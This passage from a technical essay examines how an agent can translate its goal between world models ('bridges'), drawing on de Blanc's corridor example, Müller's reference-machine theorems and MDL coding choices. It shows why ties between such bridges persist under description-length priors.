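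For the lamp in the sealed box, both bridges reproduce the old model's rules exactly, so neither has any misfit on any possible record. For the corridor, the tie depends on how we count. The bridge f sends the five new locations to 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, and g sends them to 1, 2, 3, 3, 4. Under f, a step right from new location 2 to new location 3 leaves the old location at 2, although in the old model a step right from 2 leads to 3. The step back also breaks the old rules. Under g, the steps between new locations 3 and 4 break them.

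An agent that walks from one end to the other and back breaks the rules equally often under both bridges. But if it moves only between new locations 2 and 3, its record counts only against f, and if it moves only between 3 and 4, its record counts only against g. De Blanc's criterion avoids this imbalance by weighting every combination of location and move equally, however often it occurs.

Using the raw record instead would usually break the tie, but it would replace the machine's bias with a bias from the agent's own behaviour. The result would reflect where the agent tends to walk, not what its old goal meant. The record could even count against the bridge in use. Suppose the agent wants to stand at old location 3 and translates this goal with g. New locations 3 and 4 both have utility 1, so the agent does best by moving back and forth between them, and each of these moves is evidence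 against g.

### New experiments and human judgements

Whether two bridges tie depends on the actions and observations in the two models. If the agent finds a way to open the box, it may see light in one hidden state and darkness in the other. In the old model, a lamp presumably gives light when it is on, so the two bridges are no longer tied. In this example the agent lacked a fact that it could learn with a new instrument.

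The agent already knows everything about the corridor's middle location, including its distance from each end, so no instrument would help it judge which half the location belongs to. Similarly, the agent can measure the mass of a carbon-14 nucleus as precisely as it likes without learning whether the programmers would have called the crystal diamond.

The agent could learn which bridge is intended by asking people whether the middle location belongs to the right half. Suppose it assumes that each answer has a 90% chance of agreeing with the intended bridge. A "yes" is then nine times as probable if g is the intended bridge as if f is, so it favors g by about 3.2 bits. One "yes" outweighs a gap of 2 bits, and three outweigh a gap of 7. A gap of 300 bits would require 95 more answers for g than for f.

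This is the best objection to the claim that the bias is permanent. It succeeds for small gaps but is weaker for large ones. The calculation treats the answers as independent, but 95 people who share a language and an upbringing may all be repeating one judgement, and asking the same person 95 times is no better. We might not be able to collect enough independent opinions about one state to overcome a gap of a few hundred bits.

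The agent also has to interpret the answers. One hypothesis is that g is the intended bridge and people report it correctly. Another is that f is the intended bridge and people make a systematic mistake about the middle location. Both predict the same answers, just as planners and rewards with opposite signs predict the same behaviour. The second hypothesis needs extra bits to describe the mistake, so it starts at a disadvantage on most machines. But this difference in description length is probably a few tens of bits, and some machines reverse it. The agent can therefore use human judgements to settle the choice of bridge only if it already assumes something about how those judgements relate to goals.

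### Exploration and supervised learning

Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's trouble to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future must start collecting rewards early, while it still relies heavily on its prior, so it may never gather the evidence that would correct the prior. But if every mistake in the environment is reversible and the agent looks further and further ahead, its behaviour becomes optimal whatever the prior.

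The general remedy is to add exploration. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp has phases in which it ignores rewards and maximises the information it expects to gain. On average over time, its value approaches the optimum in every computable environment and on every reference machine. Thompson sampling instead draws an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected value of Thompson sampling also converges to the optimum.

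To be safe from bad priors, BayesExp must sometimes take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be harmful or dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents with this sort of guarantee have to try everything repeatedly, unless they can be sure of near-maximal rewards forever. Every conceivable event therefore eventually either happens or becomes impossible to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to reach many parts of its environment. The guarantee can also mean little, since an agent in an inescapable trap counts as behaving optimally from then on if nothing it does there affects its reward.

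None of this exploration helps with tied bridges. The information an agent expects from an experiment is the amount by which it expects its beliefs to change, and it expects no move in the corridor to change the odds between f and g. An agent like BayesExp would therefore never take a step to decide between them. If we extended Thompson sampling to bridges, an agent with odds of 4 to 1 would act on f about 80% of the time and on g the rest, indefinitely. In the lamp example, it would keep changing its mind about whether to leave the lamp on.

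Another proposal is to have an operator control the agent's actions during a learning phase, so that the agent sees the results of actions it would never choose. This works well against the dogmatic prior in Theorem 7. When the operator forces one deviation from π, the agent receives a positive reward, which refutes the punishing environment. But a learning phase of fixed length doesn't protect against a prior that favours an environment that begins to punish deviations only after the phase ends, because the operator can't test for that in advance.

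For bridges, forced actions add nothing, because the operator has the same moves available as the agent. A learning phase could help if the operator used it to label which states of the new model count as the right half or as diamond. The benefit would then come from the labels, which have the same limits as any other human judgement.

### Long-run agreement and Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff's method who reply that different machines agree in the long run are relying on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose two priors agree on which events have probability zero. Then, with probability 1 under either prior, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same data. Solomonoff priors on different machines meet this condition because, by the invariance theorem, each gives every string at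 least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other does.

Neth argues that this reply conflicts with another the defenders need. Solomonoff priors are not computable, so no physical agent can use one exactly. Defenders usually answer that an agent can use a computable approximation, but these approximations need not agree in the long run.

The reason comes from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable prior, we can build a sequence bit by bit by computing the prior's probability that the next bit is 1, then writing 1 if that probability is below one half and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the prior is. The prior never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero. Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable sequence. Two priors may rule out different ones, in which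 case the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem fails. According to a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that Neth cites, at least one of the two priors must then give a positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as the shared evidence accumulates.

If the defenders insist on the ideal priors, they keep the long-run agreement but have a method that nobody can use. Approximations make the method usable, but the choice of machine may then matter forever. Requiring all acceptable approximations to agree on which events have probability zero would restore the theorem, but only by ruling out some computable sequences from the start, which a universal prior is supposed to avoid.

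Neth doubts that a physical agent can have beliefs that no computation could represent. This counts against the possible reply that the agent's real beliefs are the ideal ones and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Sterkenburg accepts Neth's point and adds that, for any computable method of prediction, one can choose a machine and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore excludes very little until someone specifies the machine.

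Tied bridges are a problem even on the more favourable side of the dilemma. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about the probabilities of events in the data, and these don't include which of two tied bridges is correct. Suppose two agents have ideal priors that differ only in the odds of f against g, which are 4 to 1 for the first agent and 1 to 4 for the second. They make identical forecasts about the corridor from the first step. Both want to be in the right half, and both average over the two bridges. The first agent gives the middle location a utility of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.8, however much of the corridor's history they share.

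## Attempts to single out a natural reference machine

Lasting disagreements between agents with different machines would matter less if one machine, or a small family of machines, were clearly the right choice. Müller made the most systematic search for such a machine, but proved that his method can't work.

### Machines that emulate one another at random

Müller observes that contrived machines, such as his example with a million coin flips built in, are hard to emulate. If machines emulated one another at random, the contrived ones should rarely appear.

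To make this precise, he defines a random walk on the universal machines. When the walk is at a machine U, U's first input bit determines which machine processes the rest of the input. There is one such machine for 0 and one for 1, and at least one of them is universal. If both are, the walk moves to each with probability one half. If only one is, the walk moves there. From the machine with the built-in string, the walk always moves to the natural machine, because the machine reached after a 0 can only print the string and so isn't universal. To get back, the walk would have to draw a suitable sequence of about a million bits.

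The hope was that this walk has a stationary distribution, which is a set of probabilities μ that one more step leaves unchanged:

μ(U) = Σ μ(V) · P(V → U), summed over all universal machines V.

In the long run, the walk would then spend a share μ(U) of its time at U, wherever it started. Müller wanted to use this share as a measure of how natural U is. Averaging the probabilities that all machines assign to a string, weighted by these shares, would give a probability that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

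Theorem 3.13 shows that no stationary distribution exists. The proof constructs a sequence of machines M1, M2, M3 and so on. Machine M_i reads a block of i bits. If they are all zeros, it behaves like an ordinary universal machine from then on. Any other block turns it into the next machine in the sequence, which does the same with a block of i + 1 bits. Each M_i is universal, since i zeros are enough to reach the ordinary machine. Random bits take the walk from M_i to the next machine with probability 1 − 2^(−i), so a walk that starts at M1 stays on the sequence for ever with probability at least

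1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · 15/16 · … ≈ 0.29.

Such a walk never returns to M1. The chain is transient, meaning it has a positive chance of never returning to where it started, and the long-run share of every machine is zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus because each machine mostly emulates slightly altered copies of itself.

One could leave out the virus and run the walk on a smaller set of machines. Some sets do have a stationary distribution, although Müller knows of no interesting example. For any two machines C and D in such a set, he proves that

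2^(−K_C(D)) ≤ μ(D)/μ(C) ≤ 2^(K_D(C)).

These bounds are loose. The machine V reversed the order of two bridges by giving g a one-bit program. V emulates U via one bit, and if g is short, U might emulate V via 40 bits. V's share could then be anything from a trillionth of U's to twice U's, so even a working version of the method might not identify V as unnatural.

### Why permuting the outputs defeats a unique choice

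Müller also has an argument that doesn't need the virus. Let σ be a computable permutation of the strings, such as the one that flips every bit. For any machine C, the machine σ∘C runs C and then applies σ to the output. If C emulates D via some prefix, then σ∘C emulates σ∘D via the same prefix, so the permuted machines emulate one another just as the originals do. If a set of machines with a stationary distribution is closed under σ and its inverse, then C and σ∘C have the same share, and the strings s and σ(s) have the same averaged probability (Theorem 4.6).

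This leads to a contradiction on the set of all universal machines. Permutations can turn s into infinitely many other strings, which would all need the same probability as s. Infinitely many equal positive numbers have an infinite sum, so every string would have probability zero (Theorem 4.7). A smaller set can avoid this contradiction. But if a set has a stationary distribution, so does the set obtained by permuting all its outputs, with the same shares (Theorem 4.8). How the machines emulate one another gives no reason to prefer either set.

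Müller interprets an output permutation as a renaming of the objects that the strings describe. To measure the complexity of the state of a box of gas, for example, one must first write the state as a string, listing the positions either before or after the velocities. Any two such encodings differ by a computable permutation. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail because it cannot avoid this choice of names.

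### Renaming states and choosing bridges

Müller doesn't discuss bridges, but a one-to-one bridge between isomorphic models gives each new state the name of an old one, so it is a renaming. He could not remove the freedom to choose a renaming, and that choice therefore seems to be the one that description length was meant to settle.

The consequences of requiring a measure of length to ignore the names of states depend on what the machine receives along with its program. If it receives neither model, the measure must give the same length to a bridge φ and to π∘φ, the bridge that results from renaming the old states by a permutation π. For any two one-to-one bridges, some permutation turns one into the other, so they would all have the same length and the measure would be useless for choosing between them.

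If the machine has both models, renaming the old states also changes the description of the old model, from O0 to π(O0). Ignoring names then requires only that

K(φ | O0, O1) = K(π∘φ | π(O0), O1).

This equation compares two bridges between the same pair of models only if π(O0) = O0, meaning π is a symmetry of the old model. Bridges that differ by a symmetry must have equal lengths, while all others may have different lengths. A symmetry also leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so these ties in length are also predictive ties. The two bridges for the lamp in the sealed box are an example.

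The inference is weaker when the models differ in structure. In the corridor, a bridge that uses every old location must merge two of the five new ones. There are 10 pairs to merge and 24 ways to name the four resulting groups, so there are 240 such bridges. Without the models, renaming the locations turns any of these bridges into any other, and all 240 tie. With the models, the only symmetry is the reflection, which also exchanges the two moves and the two ends. Under this reflection, the 240 bridges form 120 mirror pairs, including f and g.

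Even this tie holds only if the measure ignores the names of the moves. If descriptions can use the words "left" and "right", then "merge the middle location with its left neighbour" describes f, and the same phrase with "right" describes g. The two descriptions then differ in length if one word has a shorter code than the other.

A bridge between models of different structure also determines how many states to merge, and no renaming of states changes that. For instance, no renaming turns f into the bridge that sends all five locations to one. Müller's theorems still apply formally, because for any two bridges, some computable permutation of strings exchanges their descriptions. But this permutation may not correspond to any renaming of states, and a defender of description length could reject it as contrived. So the argument shows that a description length that is unaffected by renaming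 can't be used to choose between mirror images, but not that every comparison of bridges is arbitrary.

### Short interpreters in both directions

A more modest proposal is to accept any machine close to one we already trust. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers also requiring the agreed machine to have a short interpreter on the new one, but notes that the problem then becomes how to choose the agreed machine.

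Rathmanner and Hutter accept that picking the most natural machine for this role would be circular, but argue that the exact choice hardly matters, since all natural machines will give nearly the same complexities. They also argue that having a fixed reference point matters more than having an ideal one. In their view, serious disagreement arises only in specially designed, pathological cases.

For two bridges that are mirror images, however, there is always a machine that reverses their order by length, differs from U by only a short interpreter, and needn't be pathological. Let σ be the program that turns f into g and g into f. On the machine σ∘U, f has the length that g has on U, and vice versa. To emulate σ∘U, U needs only a prefix with the instruction to run the rest and then apply σ. Since σ undoes itself, σ∘U can use the same prefix to emulate U. The interpreter is equally long in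 both directions, so either both machines meet a requirement of short interpreters or neither does, unless U is itself the agreed machine.

Defining the natural machines as a cluster whose members can all emulate one another with short programs does not remove the need for an agreed machine. By Müller's argument, applying the same permutation to the outputs of every machine in a cluster gives another cluster with identical emulator lengths. A test based only on those lengths cannot distinguish the two clusters.

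### Choosing an encoding, or agreeing on a language

Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest thinking about encodings instead of machines. A machine's complexity values depend only on its output for each input. For a universal machine, the choice of which string stands for each simulated machine determines those outputs. Choosing a reference machine therefore means choosing an encoding, and they find it easier to argue that an encoding is natural, though they don't claim that this solves the problem.

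In the corridor example, the different ways of numbering the locations and writing the threshold test were all natural, and the choice among them decided whether f or g was shorter, so naturalness alone does not determine which is shorter.

Choosing an encoding also means choosing a prior. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, explains that universal machines yield the same priors as computable weights placed directly on the hypotheses. Anyone who calls a machine natural therefore endorses a particular set of weights.

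Averaging over all universal machines, in the hope that their quirks cancel, does not single out a natural one. The average requires a weight for each machine, and Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that any positive weights a program can approximate from below yield the prior of some single universal machine. Conversely, every universal machine's prior is such an average, so averaging rules none of them out, and someone still has to pick the weights.

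People could also agree on one language. The candidates include Levin's construction, Chaitin's version of LISP and Tromp's combinatory logic. According to Bauwens and colleagues, neither Levin's construction nor Chaitin's LISP seems to have found essential use by others. If people fix the language before anyone has seen the two world models, nobody can rig it in favour of a bridge, though it can still favour one by accident, as the rounding rules of Python and C do. When bridges tie, an agreed language makes an arbitrary choice that everyone can reproduce. That is good enough if several agents only need to act on the same bridge, but it is no evidence that the bridge is the intended one.

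Another option is to choose no machine and assert only what is true on all of them. This is the usual practice in algorithmic information theory, and *Realism about the external world* (2026) adopts it for a theory based on algorithmic probability. For example, on every machine, the probability that a run of ones continues with another one approaches 1 as the run gets longer. But for any two bridges f and g, the claim that f is shorter than g is false on some machine like V, so an agent that followed this policy could never rank two bridges.

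### Treating mirror images alike

If names are the problem, we can make the prior indifferent to them. We take any machine's weights over bridges and replace each bridge's weight with the average weight of all the bridges that the models' symmetries turn it into. In the corridor, this changes the odds between f and g from 4 to 1 to even. If there are m symmetries, the new weight is at least 1/m of the old one, so no bridge's description grows by more than log m bits. This limit is 1 bit for the corridor and about 22 bits for a model with ten interchangeable particles.

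If Müller's set of machines is closed under a permutation of the output strings, his averaged probabilities are unchanged by that permutation. For example, if every machine in the set has a counterpart in the set with all its output bits flipped, then 10111 and 01000 are equally probable. He counts this as a success, because preferring one string over the other would only reflect a quirk of some individual machine.

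A symmetric prior doesn't select a bridge, though. If the agent wants to stand in the right half of the corridor, the middle location gets a utility of 0.5, which may be the fairest reading of a goal that never covered the case. A symmetric prior also helps only where there is a symmetry. The threshold between cold and hot rooms has no mirror image, so its position still depends on the machine. By the argument of Theorem 4.7, no prior can give infinitely many renamings of the same thing equal positive weight.

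### Shared background knowledge as the reference

All these proposals are attempts to choose a machine without relying on background knowledge. An alternative is to give the machine a large body of shared knowledge, y, as further side information and measure K(φ | O0, O1, y).

This could greatly reduce the disagreement between ordinary programming languages. Suppose y is an archive of a trillion characters that includes interpreters for most languages, written in most others. Forty bits are enough to specify where an interpreter starts, and another twenty to specify its length if that is under a million characters. An interpreter that would otherwise take 10,000 bits or more to specify might then take about a hundred, including the instructions for fetching and running it.

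Background knowledge can also help for a better reason. Textbooks explain that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons. Given a library of textbooks, the bridge that the programmers of the diamond-making agent wanted is short because textbook writers use "carbon" in the same way as the programmers. Of the proposals so far, this is the only one that connects the length of a bridge with what people meant. But it works only where people have already written down the answer or something close to it, and no library contains an entry on the middle location of the corridor.

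When discussing their rule for weighing evidence against chance, Bauwens and colleagues suggest in passing that a large language model could serve as the reference machine. A language model assigns every text a probability, which roughly corresponds to 2^(−C), where C is the text's complexity. Its training on a huge amount of human writing serves as background knowledge. They welcome this because an event that someone had prophesied should count as simpler than one that nobody had mentioned. They add that people would have to agree on which model and training data to use, and they call the idea science fiction.

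To apply this to bridges, we would write each bridge as text and take −log P(text) as its length. The formulas for f and g differ only in one digit, which is 3 in f and 4 in g. If the model assigns probability 0.2 to the 3 and 0.1 to the 4, then f is one bit shorter, perhaps only because 3 is more common in similar text. Writing the bridges in words would give a different gap in length. We could instead add up the probabilities of all texts that describe the same bridge, but nobody can list them all.

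The invariance theorem doesn't limit how far two language models can disagree, because they are computable predictors and no computable predictor is universal in Solomonoff's sense. Mingard and colleagues found that neural networks with random parameters tend to compute functions that a common compression method can shorten. Sterkenburg considers this an interesting fact about those networks, but not a reason to treat their bias as an approximation of "the" universal prior. Any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring length, so it can be said to prefer what is simple by that measure.

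Instead of choosing the background knowledge, we could let the agent learn a machine from examples. Young's method does this for sets of strings. It starts with a weight on every universal machine and shifts weight towards machines that make the observed strings probable. If the true source of the strings has a starting weight of 2^(−300), the method loses at most 300 bits in total compared with a predictor that knows the source. Over 1,000 examples, that is an average of at most 0.3 bits per example.

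Translations that scientists already accept, such as the one from temperature to the motion of molecules, might serve as examples of bridges. This application is speculative because it assumes that new bridges resemble the old ones in the relevant way. There may also be too few accepted translations to outweigh the starting weights, which someone again has to choose.

### Does Solomonoff's theory support a preference for short descriptions?

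People who look for a natural machine assume that shorter descriptions are better on the right machine. Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory gives any reason to think so. The prior is usually explained as the distribution of a universal machine's output when its input is fair coin flips, which make short programs more likely to come up than long ones. But he points out that the same class of priors results if the input comes from any other computable distribution that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. A program's probability then need not depend on its length.

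These priors predict well because they dominate every computable rival, meaning that they always give at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives. They have this property however one writes them down, and Sterkenburg thinks Occam's razor adds nothing to the explanation. He says that arguments for a particular machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

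Neither the theorem nor the success of a bias towards simplicity in science gives a reason to prefer the shorter of two tied bridges. A defender can cite that success, but it consists of successful predictions, and tied bridges make the same predictions. The preference therefore needs some other support.

### Prior opinion or real kinds

One response is to accept that the choice of machine reflects somebody's opinion. Sterkenburg recounts that Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but by 2009 had come to see the choice as a necessary way of putting prior information into the method.

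Sterkenburg compares Solomonoff with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a purely logical theory of induction and arrived at a family of rules. The rules differ in a number λ, which sets how slowly a person comes to trust observed frequencies. Carnap allowed that reasonable people might choose different values. The predictions of people who do so still converge, because the frequencies eventually outweigh λ. Solomonoff's predictors have a weaker guarantee of convergence. For every universal machine, there is another machine and an infinite sequence on which the two machines' predictions never converge, although such sequences are exceptional.

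The subjective view suits bridges in one respect. A goal belongs to somebody, so that person's opinion about how to translate it matters in a way that nobody's opinion about physics does. But a programming language is a strange place to record that opinion. Programmers who had never heard of neutrons had no opinion about carbon-14, and they chose their language for other reasons. If they do have an opinion about a new state, they can give it to the agent directly.

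The opposing view is that some languages are objectively better because their basic words stand for real kinds of things. The dispute goes back to Goodman's "grue". If we take "green" and "blue" as basic, we need to mention a time to define "grue". But someone who starts with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" needs to mention a time to define "green", so the form of the definitions doesn't reveal which words are simple. Goodman's own answer was to trust the words people have used successfully in past predictions. This makes simplicity depend on a language's history, much as background knowledge does.

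David Lewis argued in 1983 that this isn't enough, with an example similar to the machine that has a one-bit program for g. For any theory, however complicated, we can define a predicate F that applies to all things in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in any other world. The theory can then be stated as just "everything is F". Lewis concluded that we can compare theories for simplicity only in a language whose basic predicates stand for natural properties, such as mass and charge. For him, which properties are natural is a fact about the world.

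If he is right, we have a reason to reject machines like V, and Neth finds no such reason in Solomonoff's framework. His view would also help us judge some bridges. A bridge that sends nuclei with six protons to "carbon atom" uses a natural property, while one that switches to seven protons after a certain date doesn't. But it is hard to find out which properties are natural. An agent's best guide is its new world model, and the selection rule already supplies that model as side information.

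Natural properties also don't help choose between rival bridges that use them equally. "Six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" both describe real kinds of nucleus, which leaves undecided whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond.

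## How the coding of a class of maps changes the ranking

In theory, agreeing on a reference machine fixes the length of every bridge, but nobody can compute these lengths, so in practice people use an explicit code. The code specifies a class of maps, then one map in that class, then the data given that map. Each code gives an upper bound on the true length, but two codes can give very different bounds for the same bridge and can rank the same two bridges differently.

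### Three codings of a corridor bridge

The bridge f sends the five new locations of de Blanc's corridor to 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, and g sends them to 1, 2, 3, 3, 4. In the simplest code, a lookup table, every definite map takes 10 bits, including the useless one that sends every location to 1. The ranking of these maps therefore depends only on the misfit term, and f and g tie.

A second code states a rule and lists the exceptions to it. Suppose the rule sends each new location to the old location with the same number, or to 4 if there is none, so the five new locations go to 1, 2, 3, 4, 4. The code then states how many exceptions there are, where they are, and where each one goes instead. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, use a code like this to choose variables for a regression. If k of m positions are exceptions, stating k takes log(m + 1) bits, and stating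 which positions they are takes the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k positions out of m. In the corridor m is 5, and each exception takes another log 3 bits, because it goes to one of the three other old locations. The bridge g has one exception and f has two, so g takes 6.5 bits on top of the rule and f takes 9.1. If we number the locations from the right instead, the two lengths swap.

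The third code is a matrix of probabilities, in which every bridge takes 150 bits at ten bits per probability. The half-and-half bridge from de Blanc's search splits the middle location between old locations 2 and 3. It fits about half a bit better than f for each full round of samples (one for every column, in both directions), so under the matrix code it ranks ahead of f from the first round. If we instead start from a definite map and list the locations to be split, the half-and-half bridge takes about 14 bits more than f: 2.3 for the location, 1.6 for the second old state and 10 for the probability. It would then need 25 to 30 rounds to make up the difference.

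The differences grow with the size of the models. Suppose there are 64 new states and 8 old ones, and a rule that divides the new states into eight equal blocks takes 20 bits to describe.

| Bridge | Lookup table | Rule with exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule exactly | 192 bits | 26 bits |
| Breaks it at 5 states | 192 bits | 63 bits |
| Breaks it at 38 states | 192 bits | 192 bits |
| Typical map with no pattern | 192 bits | 215 bits |

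A different rule would shorten a different set of bridges.

Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, point out that the invariance theorem does not help here because it applies to universal machines. A code can express every probability distribution of a given precision without being able to run arbitrary programs, and the lengths under two such codes can differ by more than a constant. They give the example of a code that writes every distribution as a full table, so that all distributions have the same length and minimising the total length amounts to choosing the best fit. Under a second code, which stores the separate mechanisms of a causal model, a model made of a few mechanisms is shorter than the full table. Under a third, models that ignore some difference between inputs, such as left and right, are shorter still.

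One of their experiments shows how much a small change in the code can affect description length. A model has to assign one of 18 mechanisms to each of ten environments. Naming a mechanism for each environment in turn takes 10 · log 18, or about 42 bits, however often the same one recurs. A second code gives the number of different mechanisms used, then which ones they are, then which environments they are assigned to. By the paper's formula, this takes about 18 bits for two mechanisms and 43 bits for seven. The same would apply to a bridge that translates ten rooms with a choice of 18 rules. Using one rule in all ten rooms would save about 38 bits under the second code and nothing under the first.

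Wendong and colleagues conjecture that a good code of this restricted kind should rank models in the same order as some universal machine does. If so, choosing such a code amounts to choosing a machine.

### What a real-valued parameter costs

Ten bits per probability was an arbitrary choice. A better choice would depend on how much data there is, because a precise value wastes bits when there are few observations.

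The calculation uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data depends on a parameter θ. For a single observation x it is

I(θ) = the expected value of (d ln p_θ(x) / dθ)².

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p it equals 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99. Now let the record contain n independent observations, and let the code spread its weight over the values of θ with density ρ(θ). The cost of stating θ follows in four steps:

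1. Divide the range into cells of width w and let the code name a cell. The cell containing θ has weight ρ(θ) · w, so naming it takes −log(ρ(θ) · w) bits.
2. Using the middle of the cell in place of the best value makes the data longer. An error of δ costs about ½ · n · I(θ) · δ² nats. (A nat is the unit of length for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If errors are spread evenly over the cell, the average of δ² is w²/12, so the average cost is n · I(θ) · w²/24 nats.
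3. Narrower cells raise the first cost and lower the second. The sum is smallest at w = √(12/(n · I(θ))), so the best precision is proportional to 1/√n.
4. Putting this width back into the sum gives a total of ½ log n + ½ log I(θ) − log ρ(θ) − 1.07 bits.

For a probability near 0.5, a uniform density and 100 observations, the best cells are 0.17 wide, and the parameter adds about 3.2 bits to the description length. Ten bits would be the right precision only after about three million observations.

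With k parameters, the cost becomes (k/2) log n + ½ log |I(θ)| − log ρ(θ) plus a constant, where |I(θ)| is the determinant of the k × k Fisher information matrix. Makalic and Schmidt (2026) derive this form in *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator*, with a constant that depends on the best shape for a cell in k dimensions. In a companion paper, *Information Geometry and Asymptotic Theory for SMML Estimators*, they explain 1/√n as the scale at which two parameter values can be distinguished from n observations. By that measure, a probability has about nine distinguishable values after 100 observations and about 90 after 10,000. They assume without proof that the best possible code works at this resolution.

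An extra parameter therefore adds ½ log n bits to the description length, which is 3.3 bits for 100 observations and 10 bits for a million. This can decide between a bridge with two free probabilities and one with three. If two bridges have the same number of parameters, the terms in n cancel, and the difference depends on the terms for the density and the Fisher information, which do not change with more data. Grünwald and Roos note that all the standard codes share the term (k/2) log n and differ by an amount that does not depend on n. Statisticians with plenty of data can usually ignore that amount, but it decides the ranking in a near-tie.

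The formula also fails at probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, where the Fisher information of a yes-or-no outcome is infinite. A definite bridge has only these probabilities, so to compare it with a probabilistic one, we have to treat the two as members of different classes.

### Even spacing in one coordinate is uneven in another

Someone with no opinion about a parameter will usually space the code's grid evenly. But statisticians write a probability as p or as its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and a grid cannot be evenly spaced in both.

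If 1,000 grid points are spaced evenly in the probability p, 200 of them lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and 10 lie between 0.985 and 0.995. If they are spaced evenly in log-odds between −10 and 10, those intervals contain about 41 and 55 points respectively, so the log-odds grid is about five times coarser near 0.5 and about five times finer near 0.99.

To turn this into bits, compare the two codes at equal precision, so that only the densities matter. A code that is even in p has density 1 everywhere. A code that is even in log-odds over that range has density

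ρ(p) = 1/(20 · p(1 − p)),

which is 0.2 at p = 0.5 and 5.05 at p = 0.99. The change of coordinate therefore adds 2.3 bits to a bridge with p = 0.5 and saves 2.3 bits on one with p = 0.99. The gap between them moves by about 4.7 bits, which changes their relative weight by a factor of 25. If the bridges differ in this way in ten separate probabilities, the gap moves by 47 bits.

Rathmanner and Hutter discuss the same difficulty for priors. Suppose we draw 1,000 balls from an urn, replacing each one, and have no idea how many will be black. We could treat every number of black balls as equally likely, or every sequence of draws. Treating every sequence as equally likely puts nearly all the probability on counts close to 500, because about 10^300 sequences have exactly 500 black balls and only one has none.

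A uniform prior over a bridge's probabilities also depends on how finely the old model divides its states. Suppose a bridge maps a state of the new model to "on" with probability p and to "off" otherwise, and the code uses a uniform prior over p. If we split "off" into "off" and "broken" and use a uniform prior over all sets of three probabilities, the density for "on" becomes 2(1 − p). This is 1 at p = 0.5 but only 0.02 at p = 0.99, so a bridge that gives "on" a probability of 0.99 becomes 5.6 bits longer after the split.

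According to Rathmanner and Hutter, either kind of change leaves the universal prior approximately unaffected. This is because a short program can convert one description into the other. But "approximately" here means up to a constant number of bits, and a shift of a few bits can reorder a near-tie.

### Codes that do not depend on the coordinate

Chris Wallace and Peter Freeman's estimator avoids the coordinate problem by keeping the Fisher term in the score. It chooses the θ that minimises

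−log p_θ(D) − log ρ(θ) + ½ log |I(θ)|.

When we change from p to log-odds, the density ρ and the square root of the Fisher information are both multiplied by p(1 − p), so their ratio, and therefore the choice, stays the same. The estimator comes from the minimum message length tradition, which Wallace and David Boulton began in 1968. *An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation* (2024) derives it from axioms instead of from coding. Makalic and Schmidt show that it differs from the best-fitting value by an amount of order 1/n, so the two nearly coincide when there is a lot of data.

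But the estimator still needs a prior. With the weight even in p, the last two terms come to 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 3.3 bits at p = 0.99. With the weight even in log-odds, they come to 3.3 bits at p = 0.5 and 1 bit at p = 0.99, so the gap still moves by 4.7 bits. A fixed prior gives the same answer in any coordinate, but people whose grids are even in different coordinates have different priors, and using the estimator doesn't remove that difference.

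Jeffreys' prior sets the missing density proportional to the square root of |I(θ)|, so equally distinguishable ranges of values get equal weight. For a probability p, the density is 1/(π√(p(1 − p))), where π is the number 3.14. The Fisher term and the density term then add up to log π, or 1.65 bits, for every value of p, so together they add the same length for a bridge with p = 0.5 as for one with p = 0.99.

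Normalised maximum likelihood does without a grid altogether. It takes the probability that the best-fitting member of the class gives to the data, and divides by the sum of the corresponding figures for all the data sets that could have occurred:

P(D) = max p_θ(D) / Σ max p_θ(D′), summed over all possible D′,

with each maximum taken over θ. The logarithm of the sum is the complexity of the class. For two tosses of a coin of unknown bias, two heads get a maximum of 1, and so do two tails. Each mixed sequence gets ¼. The sum is 2.5, so the complexity is 1.3 bits, and two heads have a code length of 1.3 bits. For 100 tosses the complexity is about 3.7 bits.

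The formula does not depend on coordinates, because the best-fitting member is the same however we label the members. Grünwald and Roos add that, of all the ways to turn a class into a single distribution, this one has the smallest worst-case excess over the best member's code length. With plenty of data, averaging over the class with Jeffreys' prior gives almost the same code lengths.

For many classes with unlimited outcomes, including the normal distributions with unknown mean, the sum is infinite. One remedy is to limit the range of θ, but there may be no natural limits. Another is to multiply each p_θ(D) by what Grünwald and Roos call a luckiness function, which specifies the values of θ for which the user wants short codes. They accept that the choice of function is often partly subjective, but defend it on the practical grounds that a user with unlucky data only needs more data to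 get good results. That defence doesn't apply to bridges in a predictive tie, because no amount of data can compensate for an unlucky choice there.

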